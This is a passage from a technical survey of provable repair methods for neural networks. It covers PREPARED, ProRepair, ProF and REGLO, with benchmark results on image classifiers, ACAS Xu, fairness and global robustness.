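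The image experiments do measure accuracy. The task was to make a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17.2 million parameters provably correct on 50 foggy images it had misclassified, even when every pixel changes by up to 0.5/255. A second set of 200 images contained the same photographs with different amounts of fog. Two further baselines, SABR and STAPS, train a network on bounds computed for small boxes.

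| Method | Regions proved, of 50 | Accuracy (79.24% before) | Other foggy images correct, of 200 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 189 | 88 s |
| DL2 loop | 50 | 73.59% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| SABR loop | 50 | 57.10% | 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS loop | 50 | 57.38% | 197 | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 113 | 20 s |

Repairing 50 small regions with PREPARED lowered the classifier's accuracy by four points. The DL2 loop lowered accuracy by slightly more, with a difference of less than two points, and took 54 times as long. PREPARED also reduced the share of test images around which the classifier is provably robust, from 75.77% to 71.45%. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it again repaired all 50 regions and lowered accuracy only from 28.85% to 28.16%, but the repaired network classified 149 of the 200 related images correctly. The SABR and STAPS loops got 192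 and 191 of those images right, but their accuracy dropped to about 20%.

In both image tests, the best result came from editing only the last layer, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the inequalities work when they pass through several layers.

Tao and Thakur used the same method to repair a 12-layer transformer that classifies sentences as positive or negative. A verifier could certify its robustness for 60 of 66 sentences before the repair and all 66 afterwards, while accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. They also trained a network to predict the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then used the method to edit its last three layers to enforce conservation of mass on every weighted average of the training inputs. On test data, the violation of mass conservation fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same level as in the simulation that produced the data, but the prediction error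 rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

### Steering internal features

Editing a network's last layers changes how it maps all of its internal features to scores. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, a tool that edits the earlier layers instead. ProRepair divides the network into a feature extractor and a final part that turns features into scores. It looks for features that the final part already maps to acceptable scores, then trains the extractor to produce them.

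The search starts with a small box around the faulty input's current features, usually extending 0.1 in each direction. A bounding tool computes a linear lower bound for each inequality in the postcondition. If every bound is non-negative throughout the box, any features in the box give an acceptable output. Otherwise, ProRepair moves the box's centre to the corner where the sum of the failed bounds is largest, and repeats the check.

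In the earlier last-layer example, the features are (1, 2), the scores are h₁ + h₂ = 3 and 2h₁ = 2, and the second class should win, which requires h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0. Each move raises the first feature by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. After six moves the centre is (1.6, 1.4), and the worst corner of its box is (1.5, 1.5), where the scores tie. ProRepair accepts ties, so a user who wants to exclude them must add a margin to the inequality.

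The tool then trains the extractor to move the input's features towards the centre of the box. The target is the centre rather than the nearest point of the box because the training signal would otherwise fade as the features approached the surface, and they might never get inside. Once the features are within 0.1 of the centre, the property must hold for that input.

In this example, editing the output layer forced a trade-off between correcting one prediction and preserving others. ProRepair avoids this trade-off because the output layer still separates the classes along the same line. However, training the extractor can move the features of other inputs, and the training objective does not prevent this, so the effect on accuracy has to be measured.

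Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair and APRNN on 15 kinds of damaged handwritten digits, with 100 images to correct in each case. For a classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, average accuracy on clean digits fell from 96.3% to 95.6% with ProRepair and to 93.4% with APRNN. Accuracy on other damaged digits rose from 75.3% to 88.1% with ProRepair and to 80.3% with APRNN.

On larger image classifiers with backdoors, ProRepair sometimes preserved much more accuracy than APRNN. One traffic-sign network started at 97.5% accuracy and had 97.3% after ProRepair but only 19.8% after APRNN. On a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was higher after APRNN (92.9%) than after ProRepair (90.5%), but the network repaired by ProRepair classified 90% of the other backdoored images correctly, compared with 30% for the one repaired by APRNN.

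### From single inputs to regions

To repair a region, ProRepair combines this procedure with bounds on the whole network:

1. It bounds every inequality in the postcondition over each box of inputs.
2. In each box where some bound fails, it takes the corner that minimises the sum of the failed bounds. If the network violates the property there, the corner joins the list of inputs to correct.
3. It trains the extractor to correct the listed inputs.
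4. It computes the bounds again for all boxes. If they all succeed, it returns the network.
5. Otherwise it halves each unproved box and goes back to step 2.

ProRepair chooses where to halve a box based on the width of each input's range and the input's estimated effect on the failed inequalities. It gives up when there are more than 10,000 boxes. The procedure resembles the counterexample loop, except that splitting tightens the bounds as the repair proceeds. It is sound because it returns a network only after the bounds prove the property on every box, but it is not guaranteed to return one.

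On ACAS Xu, ProRepair also calls a complete verifier whenever the number of boxes has doubled, starting at 100. It repaired all 36 networks in the test, while APRNN repaired eight. The repairs took 4.4 seconds on average and 21 at most, and ended with 22 to 445 boxes. When ProRepair chose where to split by width alone, it repaired 34 networks and took 7.5 seconds on average.

Ma and colleagues call the task property 2, but the formula in their appendix is stricter. In the sign convention used here, it requires "clear of conflict" to rank first when the intruder is distant and much slower, whereas Katz and colleagues require only that it not rank last. The stricter version fits the method, which allows properties to use "and" but not "or". It could also explain why the test includes all 36 networks to which property 2 applies, even though Reluplex had proved that one of them satisfies the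 original version.

If the experiment used the printed formula, the repaired networks have a stronger guarantee than property 2 gives, and it still holds under averaging. In that case, they also never advise a turn in that region, which is an error wherever the original table recommends one. Ma and colleagues did not measure accuracy on these networks because the training and test data are not public.

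The score of 36 to 8 also makes ProRepair look better than it is. One of APRNN's failures was on N₂,₉, which its developers had repaired for five properties at once after dividing the regions into 27,600 simplices. Ma and colleagues report dividing theirs into "more than 500" pieces. Their comparison also omits PREPARED, which had repaired all 47 ACAS Xu violations in its test a year earlier. That test used different properties and a different computer, so the results don't show whether PREPARED or ProRepair is better.

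### How far the bounds reach

The clearest evidence for using bounds rather than corners comes from robustness regions where only some pixels can change. With 16 free pixels in a handwritten digit, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair finished in under a second with no comparable loss. It also repaired 49 of 50 digits when all 784 pixels could change, though by no more than 0.001 each.

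The quality of the bounds then limits the repair. Ma and colleagues ran ProRepair with three bounding methods on the same CIFAR-10 tasks, 50 for each number of free input values. One method, the forward version of CROWN, passes linear bounds from the input towards the output. Another, auto-LiRPA, gives the tightest bounds of the three.

| Free input values | Intervals | CROWN, forward version | auto-LiRPA |
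|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 140 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

Interval bounds nearly match the other methods for 20 values but are useless for 160, which is about 5% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A better verifier would therefore extend the range of the repair without changing the repair method.

### Fairness

Individual fairness compares two inputs, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma et al.) makes this manageable by fixing one of them. For each person x in a chosen list, it considers the set S(x) of everyone who differs from x in a sensitive attribute such as gender. S(x) can also allow small differences in other attributes, such as a few years of age. The network outputs a single score and decides "yes" if the score is at least zero. The repair must make the decision the same for everyone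 in S(x), but that decision can be either "yes" or "no".

The ProF method works in two stages. The first computes an interval for each feature in the last hidden layer over S(x), then trains the earlier layers to narrow these intervals. If the intervals shrank to single points, everyone in S(x) would have identical features and receive the same decision. A small set of training data helps preserve accuracy. Training rarely shrinks the intervals that far, so the second stage uses mixed-integer programming to change the last layer until the decision is provably constant on each set.

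For the second stage, ProF replaces the intervals with linear expressions in the inputs, because loose bounds lead to larger changes than necessary. Ma and colleagues' example has the score

1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ is sensitive and ranges from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary between −1 and 1. The person at (4, 0) scores 0.2 and gets a "yes", but someone at (8, 1) scores −0.6 and gets a "no".

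Suppose only the output bias may change. The true minimum score is −0.6, so raising the bias by 0.6 would give everyone a "yes". Interval bounds give a minimum of −1.8 because they allow both neurons to reach 14 at once. Linear bounds, in which x₂ cancels, give −0.96. The highest score is 1, so lowering the bias by slightly more than 1 would give everyone a "no". With interval bounds, lowering the bias is a smaller change than raising it by 1.8, so the repair would turn the original "yes" into a "no". With linear bounds, raising the bias by 0.96 is the smaller change, and the person keeps the favourable decision. Loose bounds can change which decision a repair produces as well as how much it alters the weights.

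On four data sets, ProF reduced measured unfairness by an average of 95.93% on the full data and 93.16% over the whole input space. The best competing methods achieved 71.44% and 72.67%. ProF's proof covers only the sets around the people in the repair list, and its percentages measure how well the repair generalized to everyone else.

### Global robustness

Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *REGLO* (2024), address pairs of inputs without fixing either of them in advance. Their property limits how far the scores may move:

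for every x in the region X, if ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ then ‖f(x + Δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

This version lets the class change within a connected region as long as the scores change gradually, whereas the other requires nearby inputs to have the same class. If no score can move by more than ε, the predicted class cannot change wherever its score leads all others by more than 2ε. Individual fairness has the same form if only sensitive input features are allowed to change.

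REGLO begins by replacing the search for a pair of inputs with a search for a single input. Fu and colleagues prove that if the output changes by more than ε between x and x + Δ, the gradient at some point on the line between them exceeds ε divided by the diameter of the set of permitted changes. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so the task is to find the regions whose gradient exceeds this threshold. REGLO uses an integer program to find the steepest region, excludes it, and repeats until the steepest remaining region is below the threshold.

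A steep region need not contain a violation. If a single input may change by up to δ = 0.1 and the score by up to ε = 0.5, the permitted input changes run from −0.1 to 0.1, so their diameter is 0.2 and the slope threshold is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A slope of 10 exceeds this threshold, but if it lasts for only 0.01, it raises the score by 0.1. A slope of 4 also exceeds the threshold, but it causes no violation even if it continues indefinitely, because it raises the score by only 0.4 over a distance of 0.1.

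For each region it finds, REGLO uses a verifier to compare two copies of the network and bound the difference Δz between their last hidden layers. It then seeks the smallest change Δθ in the last layer's weights θ such that ‖(θ + Δθ)Δz‖ ≤ ε for every Δz within the bounds. This problem is convex, because averaging two acceptable weight changes gives another acceptable one. If the user measures the change by the total size of its entries or by the size of the largest one, the problem becomes a linear program.

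Editing the last layer also doesn't move the boundaries of the linear regions. The new weights can still make another region too steep, so REGLO repeats the search and the repair.

Fu and colleagues describe the method as sound and complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it finds a repair whenever one exists. For this property, every network has a repair, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant. A constant network is perfectly robust and, when the permitted changes are limited to sensitive inputs, perfectly fair. The value of a repair therefore depends on how much accuracy the network keeps.
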